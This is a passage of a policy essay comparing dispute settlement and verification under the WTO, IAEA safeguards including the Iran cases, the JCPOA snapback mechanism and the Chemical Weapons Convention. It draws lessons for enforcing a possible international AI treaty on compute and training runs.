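A panel that finds a violation recommends that the losing government bring its measure into line with the agreement (Article 19). It doesn't award damages for past harm, so a government that breaks the rules for two years and withdraws the measure on the last day of the reasonable period allowed for compliance generally owes nothing. If the government misses that deadline, it may offer temporary compensation, which is voluntary, or the winner may ask to temporarily suspend trade concessions of equivalent value.

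Hudec and colleagues describe an extreme case of this under the GATT, which they call the "hit-and-run" restriction. After a heavy harvest, a government would restrict agricultural imports until the end of the season, and the restriction would expire before anyone could rule on it. An illegal training run is a similar violation, except that it leaves a model behind. An AI treaty could make keeping or using that model a separate, continuing breach, so that a forward-looking order could still end it.

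Equivalent retaliation would be harder to transfer to an AI treaty. When one country raises tariffs in response to another's, the harm falls mainly on the two of them. If one country exceeded a compute cap and the complainant were allowed to exceed it by the same amount, there would be two dangerous models instead of one. The treaty would need some other sanction, such as loss of access to chips.

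Under the Understanding, a losing government that keeps its measure does not settle the matter by accepting retaliation. Full compliance is preferred to either compensation or retaliation under Article 22, and the government must keep reporting on its progress until the matter is resolved. That reporting can go on for a very long time. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *Statements by the United States* (2023) mentions a status report, numbered addendum 235, on a Japanese steel case that the United States lost in 2001.

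### An appeal court without judges

The WTO's Appellate Body should have seven members, three of whom hear each appeal. They serve four-year terms, and Article 17 requires the governments to fill vacancies as they arise. But the governments make appointments by positive consensus, so any one of them can still block an appointment, although the 1995 reforms removed its power to block a ruling.

The United States blocked the appointment of new Appellate Body members, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers, invented rules that governments had never agreed to and given its own rulings too much weight as precedent. By the end of 2018 only three members were left, according to WTO Plurilaterals' *The MPIA*, and when two of their terms ended on 10 December 2019 the Appellate Body could no longer hear new appeals. In June 2022 WTO ministers committed to discussions aimed at having a fully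 working dispute settlement system by 2024. Those discussions have not restored the Appellate Body, and in June 2026 the effort to start choosing new members failed for the 98th time, according to Moroses (2026), *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection Process Again*.

Under Article 16, once a party appeals, the Dispute Settlement Body may not consider the panel's report for adoption until the appeal is complete, which can't happen while the Appellate Body has no judges. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The panel's findings remain public, but the loser has no legal duty to comply and the winner can't obtain permission to retaliate. In effect, the loser can again block a ruling, as it could under GATT, but no longer has to defend its objection at repeated meetings.

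Some governments have prepared to retaliate anyway. WTO Plurilaterals notes that Brazil planned to do so without authorisation against countries that appeal into the void, following the European Union's 2021 example. This is understandable but hard to reconcile with Article 23, and it returns both sides to the contest of economic strength that the procedure was meant to replace.

Even so, governments still use the system. According to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, the WTO's Director-General said in 2026 that members had brought 22 new disputes in the previous two years. As under the GATT, governments also often choose not to block rulings when they can. Over those two years, the losing side let five panel reports go through without an appeal, and the parties resolved eight other disputes themselves.

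### The interim arrangement among willing members

In 2020 a group of members created a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on Article 25 of the Understanding, which lets disputants agree to arbitration. A government joins by declaring that it will use the arrangement for appeals in its disputes with other participants. When such a dispute arises, the two sides sign an agreement for that case.

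WTO Plurilaterals sets out the steps for an appeal to arbitrators. Up to 10 days before the panel is due to circulate its report to all members, either side can ask it to suspend its work, and the panel must grant the request. This keeps the report out of the ordinary adoption process, where it could stall. Either side then has 20 days to appeal. Three arbitrators, drawn at random from a pool of ten, must issue an award within 90 days of the notice of appeal. The award binds the disputants without a vote by the Dispute Settlement Body, and the usual rules on compliance and retaliation apply.

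The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* reports that Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the arrangement to 62 WTO members, who account for 60.4% of world trade. It includes the EU and its member states, China, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States, India or Russia.

The MPIA has produced two awards. In December 2022, arbitrators decided a dispute over Colombia's anti-dumping duties on frozen fries from three EU countries, and the European Commission said they had in substance ruled for the EU. In July 2025, arbitrators reversed parts of a panel's decision on Chinese intellectual property measures after the EU appealed. The EU and Türkiye also arbitrated a dispute under Article 25 in 2022, but outside the MPIA because Türkiye isn't a participant.

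There have been only two awards in six years. The Director-General argues that the number of appeals is the wrong measure and that the achievement is the members' promise not to appeal into the void. Her argument has some merit, since Costa Rica, for instance, accepted the panel's ruling when it lost a case to Mexico over avocados. WTO Plurilaterals cites research by Krzysztof Pelc finding that participants have imposed fewer trade barriers on one another, though governments that join may already have been on better terms.

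China's participation is the most interesting part for AI diplomacy. China agreed in advance to binding arbitration of appeals, and an award later went partly against it. But it has a great deal to gain from predictable trade rules, and it might well refuse the same procedure for its AI laboratories. The arrangement also doesn't bind governments that stay out. An AI treaty that made binding rulings optional would have the same gap, and the United States could again be one of the governments outside.

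### Who judges a claim of national security

Article XXI of the GATT, which the WTO kept, allows a member to take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also relate to nuclear materials, relate to traffic in arms or in other goods for supplying a military establishment, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Governments disagreed for decades over whether a panel could review a member's claim to this exception.

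*Russia – Traffic in Transit* tested this. Ukraine complained in 2016 that Russia was restricting road and rail shipments from Ukraine through Russia to Central Asia. Russia invoked Article XXI and said the panel had no authority to go further. The United States, a third party in the case, also argued that the panel could not review the claim.

In April 2019 the panel rejected that argument and then found for Russia. It reasoned that a panel can check whether there is a war or an emergency in international relations, because that is a matter of objective fact. A government may largely define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and its measures must have at least a plausible connection to them. The conflict between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 was clearly an emergency, and the transit restrictions weren't too remote from it to be plausible security measures.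 The Appellate Body could still hear cases, but neither side appealed, and the members adopted the report.

In the US steel cases, by contrast, the panels rejected the national security defence. In 2018 the Trump administration put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, citing national security. Switzerland and Türkiye were among the complainants, and a USTR case list includes their requests for consultations of July and August 2018. On 9 December 2022 panels ruled in favour of China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. The United States had cited global overcapacity in steel and aluminium, but the panels held that this did not amount to an emergency in international relations, so Article XXI did not excuse the tariffs.

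The United States responded that it would not let the WTO second-guess its security decisions, and it kept the tariffs. In January 2023 it appealed to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. The reports were therefore never adopted, and none of the four complainants that had won obtained a binding ruling.

The United States reads the words "which it considers" as leaving the whole judgment to the government taking the action. A practical argument for this reading is that three trade specialists can't see the intelligence behind a security decision and don't answer for the consequences if they get it wrong. But the reading makes the three headings almost pointless. A government that could decide for itself that there was an emergency could excuse any tariff by calling it a security measure, and the steel case shows that this is a realistic worry.

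I think the 2019 panel's approach is the better reading for trade, but it wouldn't be enough for AI.

Security is peripheral to most trade disputes, but almost every activity disputed under an AI treaty would have some connection to it. Even a security exception that panels could review could therefore excuse most breaches. The drafters would do better to leave out a general exception and list the few activities that inspectors and panels may not examine.

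### China's complaint about chip export controls

On 12 December 2022, three days after the steel reports, China filed a WTO complaint against the United States that bears directly on AI. It challenged sweeping US controls, introduced that October, on exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry said the controls "threatened the stability of the global industrial supply chains", according to Inquirer's *China starts WTO dispute against U.S. chip export curbs* (2022). Kanth (2022) reported in *Trade* that China also accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security too far.

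USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists China's legal claims. China relied on GATT rules against discriminating between trading partners and restricting exports, and on rules about publishing trade measures and applying them fairly. It also brought claims under the WTO agreements on investment measures, intellectual property and services.

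The United States responded as it had in the steel cases. Adam Hodge, a spokesman for the US Trade Representative, said that the controls related to national security and that the WTO was not the right forum, according to PC Gamer's *China petitions WTO as more countries promise semiconductor sanctions*. Taiwan asked to join the consultations, citing its 26% share of global semiconductor revenue, and USTR (2023) repeated the American position on security in reply. Russia also asked to join, but the United States refused because of the invasion of Ukraine, according to WTTL's *Russia not welcome at US China table*. The United States could refuse because a third country may join such consultations only if the accused government accepts that the country has a substantial trade interest.

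China could have requested a panel at any time from about 10 February 2023, and the United States could have delayed the panel by only one meeting. But in January 2026 USTR still listed the complaint as pending and recorded no panel request, so no panel has examined the controls.

China has not explained why it stopped there, but several reasons seem likely. Even if China won, the United States could appeal into the void, as it had just done over steel. China might also have lost, which would have given the controls a legal endorsement. Chips that can train military AI systems or run weapons simulations have a far more plausible link to security than ordinary steel, and the United States could have argued that they were goods for supplying a military establishment. China also restricts its own exports, including rare earths, and may not have wanted a panel to define how far a government can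 go in the name of security.

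## Nuclear safeguards and the Iran deal

Unlike most trade panels, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for material that a government may be hiding, so their task is closer to finding an undeclared training run. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Each of these states signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that follows a common model.

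The two sides in a safeguards dispute are the state and the IAEA. A rival government can't bring a case in its own name, but it can pass information to the IAEA and, if it has a seat on the agency's Board of Governors, propose a resolution.

### From an inspector's report to the Security Council

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute sets out how the agency handles non-compliance. Inspectors report it to the Director General, who heads the agency's staff and passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and reports it to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. If the state does not correct the problem within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off nuclear assistance and ask for equipment and material back. Those penalties have little effect on a state that builds its own equipment, so for such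 a state any serious consequences would have to come from the Security Council.

The Board has 35 member states and decides by a simple majority of those present and voting. No member has a veto, and the accused state has a vote only if it sits on the Board. The outgoing Board designates about a third of the members for their advanced nuclear technology, and the IAEA's full membership elects the rest. A similar board for AI would give permanent seats to the United States and China, the two states others would most want to inspect.

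Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the process as automatic in theory, but in practice people exercise judgement at every step. The Director General largely decides what to raise with the Board (Carnegie Endowment, 2011), although he must urgently alert it to any fact that may require it to intervene. The Board then decides whether a failure is serious enough to count as non-compliance, a term the Statute doesn't define. By 2022 there had been only six cases of safeguards non-compliance.

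The Board also chooses when to tell the Security Council. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* stresses that the Board "shall" report non-compliance, which makes reporting a duty. But the Statute sets no deadline, and *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* notes that the Board can take the later steps of the process together or one after another. The Board has twice made a finding against Iran and postponed the report, by about four months after the 2005 finding and by almost 15 months after the June 2025 finding.

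### Paragraphs 18 to 22 of the model agreement

The model agreement is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Five of its paragraphs cover disputes and what happens when verification fails.

- **Paragraph 18** covers urgent action. If the Board decides, on a report from the Director General, that the state must do something "essential and urgent" for verification, it can call on the state to act without delay. It can do this even if a dispute procedure is already under way, so a state can't keep inspectors waiting by starting one.
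- **Paragraph 19** covers failed verification. If the Board finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion, it may report the state to the Security Council and use its other powers under Article XII.C. It must take account of how much assurance the safeguards did provide, and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.
- **Paragraph 20** requires the state and the agency to consult on any question of interpretation or application if either asks.
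- **Paragraph 21** lets the state put such a question to the Board and take part in the discussion.
- **Paragraph 22** provides for binding arbitration at either side's request, if negotiation or another agreed procedure has not settled the dispute. Each side names one arbitrator and those two elect a chair. If a place is still empty after 30 days, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to fill it.

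The only disputes that paragraph 22 excludes from arbitration are those about a finding under paragraph 19 or about what the Board does as a result. A state can ask arbitrators whether it has to declare a certain type of facility, but it can't ask them to overturn a finding that could lead to sanctions. Earlier safeguards agreements also provided for binding arbitration. Fisher (2023) finds arbitration clauses in the agency's item-specific agreements, which cover only particular material, equipment and facilities.

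The practical argument for the exception is that arbitration might take many months, and a state with enough enriched uranium could build a weapon in that time. The objection is that the exception denies the accused state an independent judge when that state has the most to lose. A drafter could meet both concerns by letting the Board act at once and arbitrators review the finding afterwards, but the model agreement doesn't do this.

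The exception may also be narrower than it appears, because it mentions only findings under paragraph 19. The Board can find non-compliance under Article XII.C of the Statute without making a finding under paragraph 19, as it did with Iran in 2005. On a literal reading, Iran could then have asked arbitrators whether it had breached its agreement. An AI treaty would need to explicitly exempt all of its board's findings from arbitration to make them final.

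These paragraphs don't expressly oblige the state to accept a finding under paragraph 19. No arbitrator can reverse the finding, but its practical effect depends on what the Security Council does next. The Board can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on a legal question if the UN General Assembly authorises the request, but the accused state can't require the Board to do so.

### Who has to prove what

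To find non-compliance, the Board has to point to something the state did or failed to do, such as leaving uranium out of a declaration. Under paragraph 19, the Board only has to find that the agency can't rule out diversion, so any serious doubt counts against the state. The agency also doesn't have to prove a motive, because paragraph 28 defines diversion to include diversion "for purposes unknown".

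The doubt usually begins with accounting. For each area of a nuclear site, the agency states how much material is unaccounted for over a given period and how accurate that figure is. Measurements are never perfect, so some material is nearly always unaccounted for, and someone has to judge how much is too much. Someone would have to make the same judgment about the leftover chip-hours in compute accounting. If an AI treaty copied paragraph 19, an accuser would only need to show that inspectors couldn't tell whether a state had used those hours for a forbidden training run.

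This rule is sensible when the accused state controls nearly all the evidence, because otherwise a government could defeat any complaint by denying access. But the rule becomes harsher as states have to account for more things. In 1995 the Director General proposed that safeguards should give assurance both that states had not diverted declared material and that they had no undeclared activities. According to Arms Control Law's *On the scope of IAEA safeguards in Iran* (2013), the United States, Australia and Japan supported the proposal, while several other Board members objected. Cuba's governor said that the purpose of the agreements was to detect diversion swiftly.

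A state can account for all the nuclear material in its declared plants, but it can't prove that it has no secret plants. Hidden data centres would create the same difficulty. A fairer rule for AI would list what an accused state must provide, perhaps chip purchase records, power data and access to named sites. Once the state had provided these, the presumption against it would end unless new evidence appeared.

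Paragraph 19 also makes no exception for a state that is not to blame for the failure. Iran argued in 2026 that it couldn't safely admit inspectors to nuclear sites that the United States and Israel had bombed. That may be partly an excuse, since Iran has also withheld written reports on its nuclear material, which would not require anyone to enter a damaged building. But the argument would be stronger for a government whose data centre logs a rival had wiped in a cyberattack, and an AI treaty should specify what happens in that case.

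### The finding of September 2005

The Board's first finding of non-compliance against Iran, on 24 September 2005, concerned nuclear material and facilities that Iran had failed to declare. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005) relied on breaches that the Director General had described in a report of 10 November 2003, so the Board had known about them for more than 22 months. The resolution also acknowledged that Iran had made good progress in correcting them.

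The Board also found that Iran's history of concealment had left an "absence of confidence" in its programme, and that this raised questions for the Security Council. It set no date for a report. *IAEA Sets Process For Sending Iran To Security Council* (2005) reported no firm timetable, but said diplomats expected nothing before November.

The report followed in February 2006. The Security Council then required Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and cooperate with the agency. Iran did not comply, and the Council imposed four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010. The sanctions passed because Russia and China, which had both abstained on the 2005 finding, voted for them.

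### The finding of June 2025

The second finding took longer to prepare. Since 2019 the agency had been asking Iran to explain uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. Between 2020 and 2024 the Board passed five resolutions that called on Iran to cooperate and described the required steps as "essential and urgent", the language of paragraph 18.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate was non-compliance with its safeguards agreement (*NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). It cited the Director General's conclusion that Iran had not declared nuclear material and activities at three sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency had concluded that the sites were part of an undeclared programme that ran until the early 2000s. It could not determine whether the material from them had been used up, mixed with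 declared material or kept outside safeguards.

This time the Board separately found, under Article 19 of Iran's agreement, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. This finding clearly fell within the exception to arbitration. The Board again postponed the report to the Security Council and listed four things Iran had to do, including explaining the particles and saying where the material was now.

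Iran responded the same day by announcing a new enrichment plant "in a secure location" (Michigan Public, *Iran says it will create a new uranium enrichment facility*, 2025). On 13 June Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities, and on 22 June the United States bombed three of them. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons (IAEA, 2026). An attack on that scale takes far more than a day to prepare, so the vote can hardly have caused it. Still, a government that receives an adverse finding from an AI inspectorate may remember that the attack followed the vote, and be even less willing to show inspectors where its most valuable facilities are.

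Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the attacks. The two sides later agreed on a process for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled it in November 2025 when the Board passed another critical resolution (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). In June 2026 the Board called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026.

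The figures below for September 2005 come from the IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) and those for June 2025 from AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

| Board decision on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005: non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Venezuela |
| February 2006: report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela |
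| June 2025: non-compliance and failed verification | 19 | 3 | 11 | Burkina Faso, China, Russia |
| November 2025: call for full compliance | 19 | 3 | 12 | China, Niger, Russia |
| September 2026: report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | China, Niger, Russia |

Some of the later totals fall short of 35 because not every member voted. One member was behind on its dues in September 2026, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Under the Statute, a member that owes two years' contributions normally loses its vote.

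### Whether a board of states can judge fairly

Iran has always objected that the Board votes politically. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) blamed the first finding on pressure from "certain powers with excessive ambitions". In September 2026 Iran's ambassador said the decision to report his country was a "political tool". Iran, Russia and China warned in a joint statement against politicising a technical matter, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

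Political voting can protect an accused state as well as condemn it. The Board did not call the breaches in the 2003 report non-compliance until diplomacy between Iran and the Europeans had broken down. Russia and China voted to report Iran in 2006 and against doing so in 2026, although the agency had far less access to Iran's nuclear material by then. Their worsening relations with the West are a more likely explanation for the change than anything inspectors found.

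The reply is that inspectors, not the Board, gather the evidence. They and the Director General reported on the undeclared sites before any government voted, and a state that dismisses the vote as political still has to explain the uranium particles. The 2005 majority included India, Ghana, Ecuador and Singapore as well as the United States and its close allies. The decision to involve the Security Council is also political by nature, and scientists would have no particular authority to make it.

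On this record, politics influenced when the Board acted and what followed much more than it influenced the facts the Board relied on. An AI treaty could protect fact-finding by having the inspectorate publish its factual conclusions under its own name before a board of states votes on the consequences. Governments could still refuse to act on a hidden training run, but they couldn't vote to declare that the inspectors had found nothing.

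### The dispute procedure in the 2015 deal

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants in the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* were the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. The deal was a set of political commitments, but the UN Security Council endorsed it in *Resolution 2231* (2015), which gave binding force to the deal's most important remedy, the return of UN sanctions.

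The deal allowed at most 24 days to settle a dispute about access. If the IAEA wanted to visit an undeclared site, it and Iran had 14 days to agree on how to resolve the agency's concerns. If they failed, a Joint Commission of the eight participants had seven days to decide what Iran should do, either by consensus or by five votes. Iran then had three days to do it. The United States, the three European governments and the EU had five votes, so they could outvote Iran, Russia and China. After the United States left the deal, the other four were one vote short.

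Paragraph 36 covered wider complaints, which Iran could bring against any other participant and any other participant could bring against Iran. The complaint went first to the Joint Commission, which had 15 days to resolve it. Any participant could then refer it to the foreign ministers for another 15 days. Either side could also ask for an Advisory Board, alongside the ministers' review or in place of it, with one member chosen by each side and a third who was independent. The board had 15 days to give a non-binding opinion, which the Joint Commission then had up to five days to consider.

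If the complaint was still unresolved, a complainant that considered the issue "significant non-performance" could stop carrying out its own commitments, notify the Security Council, or both. Once notified, the Council had 30 days to vote.

The procedure took 35 days inside the deal (15 + 15 + 5) and 30 at the Security Council, or 65 in total. The ministers and the Advisory Board could work in parallel, so using both added no time. The Joint Commission and the ministers could extend their deadlines, but only by consensus, so the complainant could refuse an extension. A large training run could finish within 65 days, but the procedure was far quicker than the WTO's two and a half years.

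### How the reversed vote works

Normally the Security Council can impose sanctions only if at least nine of its 15 members vote for them and no permanent member vetoes them, so Russia or China alone could have protected Iran. Under Resolution 2231, however, the Council voted on whether to keep sanctions lifted. If no resolution to do so passed within 30 days of the complaint, the old sanctions returned automatically, a process known as snapback.

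Russia could vote to keep the sanctions lifted, but it could not veto their return, because no resolution was needed to reimpose them. The United States, Britain or France could veto the resolution needed to keep them lifted. This reversal resembles the WTO's negative consensus, but it was harder on the accused, because nobody had to rule that Iran had broken the deal. A participant's own view that Iran had done so was enough to bring back the sanctions, unless the Council passed the resolution. The only neutral opinion in the process was that of the Advisory Board's independent member, and the Board's advice was not binding.

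Affaki (2020), in *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back*, remarks that few observers paid attention to these two paragraphs during the celebrations of 2015. Iran accepted the bargain in them only because sanctions were already in place. Snapback can punish a state only by restoring an earlier penalty. Negotiators of an AI treaty might create such a penalty by suspending controls on chip exports to states that join and having the controls return by default after a complaint. That would put pressure on China but very little on the United States, which designs the most advanced chips.

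The remedy was also unequal. Iran had the same right as the other parties to notify the Security Council, but doing so could only have brought sanctions back on Iran. Its one useful remedy was to stop complying. It began doing so in 2019, citing paragraph 36, a year after the United States left the deal and restored its own sanctions.

The Europeans couldn't use snapback to restore only a few sanctions in response to a limited breach, and restoring all of them might have ended the deal. Iran Watch's *JCPOA Dispute Resolution Mechanism* shows that they opened the dispute procedure on 14 January 2020, extended the talks nine days later, and extended them indefinitely on 4 February. No Advisory Board seems to have ever met.

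### The American attempt of 2020

President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018. In 2020 his administration asked the Security Council to extend a UN arms embargo on Iran that was due to expire that October. Only the Dominican Republic voted with the United States on 14 August. Six days later the administration notified the Council of significant non-performance by Iran and claimed that the 30 days had begun.

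The legal question was whether the United States still counted as a participant in the deal. Resolution 2231 let a "participant State" send the notice, and an earlier paragraph listed the participants by name, including the United States. American lawyers argued that this list was a fixed definition, which the withdrawal had not changed. Opponents argued that a state that had announced the end of its participation could not be a participant. Russia also cited the ICJ's 1971 advisory opinion on Namibia, which held that a party that disowns its obligations can't keep the rights that go with them.

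The American reading has some support in the text, since nobody amended the list. But it would allow a state to abandon every duty under an agreement and still use the agreement's harshest penalty, which the drafters are very unlikely to have intended. Britain, France and Germany rejected the notice, as did most of the Council. The Council's president took no action on it, citing disagreement among members, and the Secretary-General declined to treat the sanctions as restored.

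On 19 September 2020 the United States declared that UN sanctions on Iran were back in force, but almost no other country applied them. A report to the UN Security Council quotes the deal's remaining members as welcoming "the prospect of a return of the United States", so they clearly thought it had left the deal. The Biden administration withdrew the notice behind the US declaration in February 2021.

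### The European notice of August 2025

Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October 2025, along with the power to restore sanctions. Britain, France and Germany sent their notice on 28 August. The deal had capped enrichment at 3.67%, but by then Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. It needed nine votes from the 15 members and got four, so it would have failed even if the permanent members had no veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the deadline by six months also got four votes. The sanctions returned on 27 September, or 28 September GMT.

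The three European states had never left the deal, so the objection that defeated the United States did not apply to them. Iran, Russia and China rejected their notice on other grounds:

- They said that the Europeans had broken the deal themselves, by failing to deliver its economic benefits and by keeping some of their own sanctions past the agreed date, so they had lost the right to complain. The Europeans replied that Iran had breached first and on a much larger scale.
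- They said that the Europeans had skipped the required steps. The Europeans pointed to the procedure they had opened in January 2020. Whether talks that everyone had agreed to extend indefinitely can count as exhausted is a fair question, and the deal doesn't answer it.

The Europeans have the better reading of Resolution 2231. The 30 days begin when a participant notifies the Council of a breach it believes is significant, and the resolution doesn't require the complainant to have a clean record. The argument about skipped steps is stronger, because paragraph 37 of the deal calls for the complainant to describe its good-faith efforts to use the procedure. But the paragraph doesn't specify who judges whether those efforts were enough.

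No court or tribunal had the power to decide whether the notice was valid in 2020 or in 2025, so the outcome depended on how many governments, and which UN officials, treated it as valid. The General Assembly could still ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on the European notice, since the question is mostly one of interpretation. An AI treaty with an automatic penalty would need someone to rule within a few days on whether a complaint was properly made, even if nobody ruled on the breach itself.

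### Where matters stand in late 2026

Governments disagree about whether UN sanctions on Iran are in force. Britain says that they bind every UN member. Russia and China say that the sanctions ended permanently when Resolution 2231 expired, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Russia's representative told the Security Council that snapback had never taken place, as Mehr News Agency's *Russia, China veto US resolution about Iran sanctions* reports.

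The reversed vote took away the Russian and Chinese vetoes only once. Monitoring the sanctions requires ordinary decisions, which the two governments have been able to block. The committee that oversees the sanctions has no chair and can't work. The Council authorised a panel of experts to watch for violations, but members never approved anyone to serve on it, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026). On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate for a year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained. The mandate was due to expire on 26 September, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). France said it would study how to ensure the sanctions are enforced. One possibility, according to NDTV,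 is a monitoring team of willing governments, like the one formed after Russia's 2024 veto ended the UN panel on North Korea.

The Board's report of September 2026 faces the same obstacle. The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that sending the 2025 finding to the Council required a separate resolution. New measures against Iran would need the consent of Russia and China, which opposed sending the report.

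The agency knows less than it did before the 2025 finding. According to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026), Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board on 18 November 2026 that Iran had not provided information on its declared nuclear material and facilities, or given inspectors access to them, since the war of June 2025. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but they have never seen the new enrichment plant at Isfahan and can't verify the stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%. Iran says inspections can't resume until the United States lifts its military threat.

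## The Chemical Weapons Convention: questions, inspections and findings of blame

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It lets any party start a procedure against any other, which nuclear safeguards do not. A party that suspects another can demand an explanation or ask for inspectors to visit a site it chooses.

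The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, administers the convention. Every party sits in its Conference, and 41 at a time sit on its Executive Council. A Director-General heads the Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors. The Secretariat establishes the facts and governments judge them, as Trapp (2019) explains in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Judging can be difficult even when the chemistry is clear, because the treaty defines a chemical weapon largely by its purpose. Chlorine is legal for treating water, for example, but not for dropping on a town. Computing power poses the same problem, because the same chips can do permitted and forbidden work.

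### Asking for an explanation

The procedure in the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX* begins when a party that doubts another's compliance asks it for clarification. The other party then has 10 days to reply with enough information to settle the doubt (paragraph 2).

The questioner can also go through the Executive Council (paragraph 4). The Council has 24 hours to pass the question on, the accused state has 10 days to answer, and the Council has another 24 hours to forward the answer. If the questioner is not satisfied, it can ask the Council to obtain further clarification. The Council may then call on the Director-General to form a group of experts, who examine the available information and write a factual report. After that, the questioner can request a special session of the Council. If the doubt is not resolved within 60 days, the questioner can seek a special session of the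 whole Conference, which requires the support of a third of the parties.

Both of these meetings can only recommend measures, so the one firm obligation in the clarification procedure is to reply.

Britain did not use the procedure in March 2018, after someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent of Soviet origin. It gave Russia until the end of the following day to explain. Russia refused, and objected that Article IX allowed it 10 days. Trapp agrees that Britain's demand did not follow the article. Britain ran a national criminal investigation and asked the Secretariat to confirm the identity of the agent. It also alluded to an undeclared part of Russia's old weapons programme, but never formally raised this at the OPCW as non-compliance. Russia proposed a joint investigation, which the Council rejected that April by 15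 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

Western governments followed the procedure more closely after the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill from a similar nerve agent in August 2020. On 5 October 2021, 45 parties put formal questions to Russia under paragraph 2. Russia responded within the 10 days, but mostly with its own questions for Western governments, which complained that it had not answered theirs.

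The deadline therefore produced a reply but little information. The reply is supposed to be "sufficient to answer the doubt", but no one is appointed under the article to decide whether it is. Even so, the Western governments were in a better position in 2021 than Britain was in 2018, when Russia could object to Britain's ultimatum on procedural grounds unrelated to the poison. In an AI treaty, even an evasive written answer could be useful, because inspectors could later compare it with a data centre's logs.

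### An inspection that takes 31 votes to stop

A party can request a challenge inspection of another party's suspected site without first asking for clarification. The site can be any place under the accused state's control, declared or not, and that state has no right to refuse (paragraphs 8 and 10). The Director-General only has to give the accused state 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country.

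The Executive Council can stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must vote against the inspection within 12 hours (paragraph 17). The accuser and the accused can't take part, but the threshold stays the same. If both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members have to agree, so a merely doubtful request would almost certainly go ahead.

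Under the nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members vote for it, according to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996). The treaty has not entered into force, so no government has been able to use this procedure.

| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests |
|---|---|---|
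| If the Council does nothing | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes needed | 31 of 41 to stop it | 30 of 51 to approve it |
| Time for the Council to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Possible penalties for an abusive request | Paying some of the costs | Paying for the preparations, losing the right to request inspections for a time, or losing the right to sit on the Council for a time |

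The Federation of American Scientists' commentary on the test ban treaty, *Article IV*, describes a long dispute over how inspections should be authorized. Supporters of a "red light" wanted inspections to go ahead unless the Council voted to stop them. Supporters of a "green light" wanted the Council to approve each one, and some of them wanted to require a two-thirds majority, which would have been 34 votes. The compromise of 30 votes is halfway between that and a bare majority of 26.

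The default matters most for governments that would rather not take sides. An abstention helps the accuser under the chemical treaty but helps the accused under the test ban treaty. Abstentions are common in such votes. When the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, 19 of its 35 members (54%) voted in favour. Under the test ban treaty, 54% would not have been enough even to send inspectors, which requires the support of 59% of the Council.

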